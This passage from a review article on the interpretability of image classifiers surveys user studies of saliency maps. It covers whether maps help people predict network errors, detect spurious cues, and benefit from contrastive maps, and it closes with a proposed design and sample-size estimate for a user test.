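| Picked the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the network's prediction | 48.0% | 35.6% | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network was right, people did much better than chance, so the maps gave them real information. When it was wrong, they identified the correct class at close to chance, but on the bird photographs they still identified the network's prediction more than half the time. Faithful maps should produce this pattern. If features in a photograph led the network to the wrong species, a faithful map highlights those features, and they may be just as misleading to a person. People's failure to catch mistakes therefore does not prove that the maps are unfaithful.

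In a simpler "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction with its map and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects, in the case of methods based on stored examples, that people answer inconsistently when *HIVE*'s questionnaires ask them to rate vague ideas on fine-grained numerical scales. For heatmaps, this objection would apply to the confidence ratings in the agreement task, but hardly to a choice among four maps.

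### Predicting what the network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built a test on this idea and ran it with 1,150 people:

1. Show a participant five images, each with the network's answer and, in most groups, a map.
2. Show seven new images without maps, and ask what the network will answer.
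3. Repeat both steps twice more, for a total of 15 training and 21 test images.
4. Divide the group's accuracy by that of a group that never saw any maps.

The result is the method's utility, where a value above 1 means that the maps helped. Hiding the maps during the test prevents people from reading the answer off them. Each person took part in only one condition, so practice with one method could not help with another. A control group saw heatmaps that marked visually prominent regions and did not depend on the network. This tested whether seeing any heatmap makes people pay closer attention.

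The three tasks each had two possible answers. In the first, an Inception network classified huskies and wolves mostly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two plant families by their leaves, which non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two species it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. In each animal task, half the network's answers were wrong, so people who just named the animal would score 50%.

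| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the network (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky result is the clearest evidence in these studies that saliency maps can help. Averaged over the three rounds, people predicted the network's output correctly 62% of the time without maps and 82% with Grad-CAM. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also improved accuracy significantly, but the control did not, so extra attention can't explain the gain. On the leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but still significant improvements. No method helped on the foxes.

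Differences between the tasks explain much of this pattern. The husky network relied on the background rather than the animal, and a coarse map can show this almost completely, as well as a fine one can. For leaves, the useful features include the veins and the edge. A detailed map can direct a beginner to them, which may be why the plain gradient did relatively better there, but the beginner still has to work out what differs. For the foxes, a map that marks the face of both animals doesn't show how the network tells the faces apart.

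Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. Across the three tasks, the more alike the regions were, the less useful the maps were. But the foxes' marked regions looked similar with every method, so much of the correlation comes from differences between the three tasks, which also differ in many other ways. It's also possible that no explanation could have taught people the fox network's errors from 15 examples. The two fox species are only two of the dataset's 1,000 classes, so the result doesn't show that maps are useless on ImageNet in general.

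### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

The husky experiment suggests that maps can reveal shortcuts, but the background in that experiment was large, visible and wrong for many of the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on images in which one class carried an artificial cue: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes. They called a network "spurious" if it then switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it almost never did.

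Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. They used SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or the predictions alone.

People gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not they knew about possible cues. Only TCAV, which tests whether a network relies on a concept the user names in advance, brought the median below 3, and only among people who knew about the cues. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps are ineffective for this purpose.

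The evidence on SmoothGrad is a little more favourable. Among people who didn't know about the cues, the fall from 4 to 3 was statistically significant, while their median for the normal classifier stayed at 4. The maps seem to have made some people suspicious without convincing them to reject the classifier, so they would still be of little use to a hospital that needs a clear decision. The estimates are also rough, because the 200 people were spread over eight combinations of briefing and explanation.

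Their automatic measurements also show that the four gradient-based methods they tested tended to mark a text tag even if the network didn't use it. Guided backpropagation was best at marking a tag the network did rely on, but it also raised the most false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on the blurred background. If the images contained no cue, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the network.

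When someone already suspects that a network relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing maps for the class associated with that cue, on images that contain it. Comparing these maps with those from a network known not to use the cue would guard against false alarms, as Yang and Kim's contrast score does.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the benefit

Several of these groups also checked whether the maps that score well on a benchmark are the ones that help people. Nguyen and colleagues took 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset, scored the maps with the pointing game, IoU and the box test, and correlated these scores with how often users made the right decision. The correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on both datasets.

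These figures understate the true relationship, because only about two people judged each photograph with each method. Suppose the share of people who would judge a photograph correctly averages 89%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across photographs. With two people per photograph, even a score that tracked this share perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the observed results. The correlations also use accuracy with the map, not the improvement over having no map. A large, clear object is easy to localise and makes the photograph easy to judge, which could produce a positive correlation even if nobody looked at the map.

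Correlations near zero still suggest that better localisation does not make a map noticeably more useful. Kim and colleagues also found that, for Grad-CAM, people's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with the map's pointing game result, the share of its total saliency inside the box, or its IoU.

Colin and colleagues tested whether faithfulness, measured by the deletion score, predicted how useful a method was to people. Across their methods and tasks it was a poor predictor, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. With six methods per task, a weak positive relationship would be easy to miss. Deletion also favours scattered pixels, which are hard for people to read.

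None of these studies covers every benchmark score, and none tested average drop. But anyone who claims that a higher score means a more useful map needs evidence from studies with people, because most of the existing evidence is against that claim.

### What a location cannot convey

Even a perfect saliency map would leave out much of what people want to know, such as which property of the marked region mattered. If a map marks a fox's ears, the network may have used their shape, colour, size or fur texture. Someone who wants to predict the network's answer for the next fox needs to know which. Colin and colleagues describe this as the difference between "where" and "what".

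Nearest neighbours probably did better than maps on ImageNet because they show what the predicted class looks like. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as "lorikeet". A heatmap on the bird doesn't help people spot the mistake, but three photographs of lorikeets do, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks. Nearest neighbours failed on dogs, since three photographs of a similar breed look right to anyone who doesn't know the breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also list studies outside image classification in which highlighting improved people's decisions, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. A highlighted word is more helpful than a highlighted patch of fur because the reader can see at once what it means.

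Maps also don't show how regions combine. Suppose one bicycle-recognition network has a confidence of 0.9 when both a wheel and the handlebars are visible and 0 otherwise, while a second has a confidence of 0.9 when either is visible. For an image that shows both parts, SHAP divides each network's prediction equally, giving the wheel and the handlebars 0.45 each. The two maps are identical, so a user who saw only the maps couldn't predict that covering the wheel would reduce the first network's confidence to 0 and leave the second's unchanged.

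Third, an ordinary map for "husky" omits the class that husky is being compared with. Fur may be good evidence that an animal is a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but useless for deciding between a husky and a malamute.

### Scoring maps by the question a user asks

This last omission is easier to repair than the others, because one can compute a separate map for each comparison. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort explanations by whether they concern a class alone or a class against an alternative, and by whether they concern a single class or a group such as all dogs. Grad-CAM adapts easily. Replacing the class score in its weights with a difference gives a map for "why A and not B?":

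$$\alpha^{A,B}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (S^A - S^B)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The existing deletion metric covers the question "why a husky?". Elisha and colleagues add four metrics for other questions. Each blacks out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the most important, and takes the area under a curve. For a group of classes, the sum of the members' scores replaces the score of a single class.

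| Question | Score | What raises it as pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | CCS | A wide gap between the two classes' confidences |
| Why a husky and not another dog? | CGC | Confidence in "husky" falls and in other breeds rises |
| Why a dog? | PGS | Average confidence in all the dog classes falls |
| Why a dog and not a cat? | CGS | Confidence in the dog classes falls and in the cat classes rises |

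They tested ten methods on ImageNet, COCO and a filtered version of VOC. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that three of the four authors helped develop, came first on all four scores with every network. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its CCS was 25.1, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients.

The framework is more persuasive for making maps than for ranking methods. With ResNet-50, all four scores rank the five tested methods in exactly the same order, on both ImageNet and VOC. If the best method to use depended heavily on the question, at least some of the rankings should differ.

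CCS may also give high scores to uninformative maps. For a map of the evidence that favours B, CCS is the confidence in A minus the confidence in B after the removal. In the experiments, A is the network's top prediction, so this difference is large before anything is removed. A map that ranked irrelevant background first would keep it large for many steps. The published tables include no control map to test this.

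Elisha and colleagues describe their scores as aligned with what users want to know, but they tested the scores on networks, not people. In a simple user study, one group could learn from ordinary fox maps and another from maps for "why a kit fox and not a red fox?", and both groups could then predict the network's answers. If the second group did no better, users probably need to know what the network detects in the highlighted regions, which contrastive maps don't show either.

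### Adding a small user test to a benchmark

Predicting the network's answers is the best general-purpose task for a benchmark, because it measures understanding of the network and requires no expert knowledge. VOC suits it well, since a multi-label network already answers a yes-or-no question about each class. A test for two saliency methods could go as follows:

1. Choose a class that the network often gets wrong, such as "chair" if it misses many chairs. Collect equal numbers of images in which it correctly detects a chair, misses one, sees one that isn't there, and correctly sees none. A participant who only looks for chairs will then be right half the time.
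2. Assign each person at random to one of four groups: no map, a heatmap from a salient-object detector, or one of the two methods. Resize and colour all the heatmaps in the same way.
3. Show 15 training images with the network's answers and the group's maps. Then show 21 new images without maps and ask, "Will the network say there is a chair?" Draw the images at random for each person from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few photographs.
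4. Run the same test on a network with a planted cue that a map can show, such as a marker on the images of one class. If the maps don't help there either, the instructions or the task are probably at fault.

The main outcome is the percentage of the network's answers that people predict correctly. People who see a useful method's maps should score higher than both the group without maps and the group with the salient-object detector. Researchers should name this outcome before collecting data. They should also report results separately for images the network got right and images it got wrong, because otherwise a map that only makes people trust the network could seem to help them understand it.

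The number of people depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the benefit is $\delta$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a benefit of 10 points requires 16 people per group, 5 points requires 64, and 3 points requires 178. Colin and colleagues' 30 per group were plenty for a benefit as large as Grad-CAM's on the huskies, but too few for a small one. A pilot with ten people per group would give a rough value for the standard deviation.

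Each network requires four groups of 64 participants, or 256 people. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for a session of five to eight minutes, and Kim and colleagues spent the same per person on a Grad-CAM study. At that rate, participants would cost about $360 per network, before platform fees and replacements for people who fail the attention checks. Kim and colleagues found that the time and skill needed to design the study and its screens were a greater burden than the payments. Both groups have published their code, which reduces the design work for anyone who reuses it.
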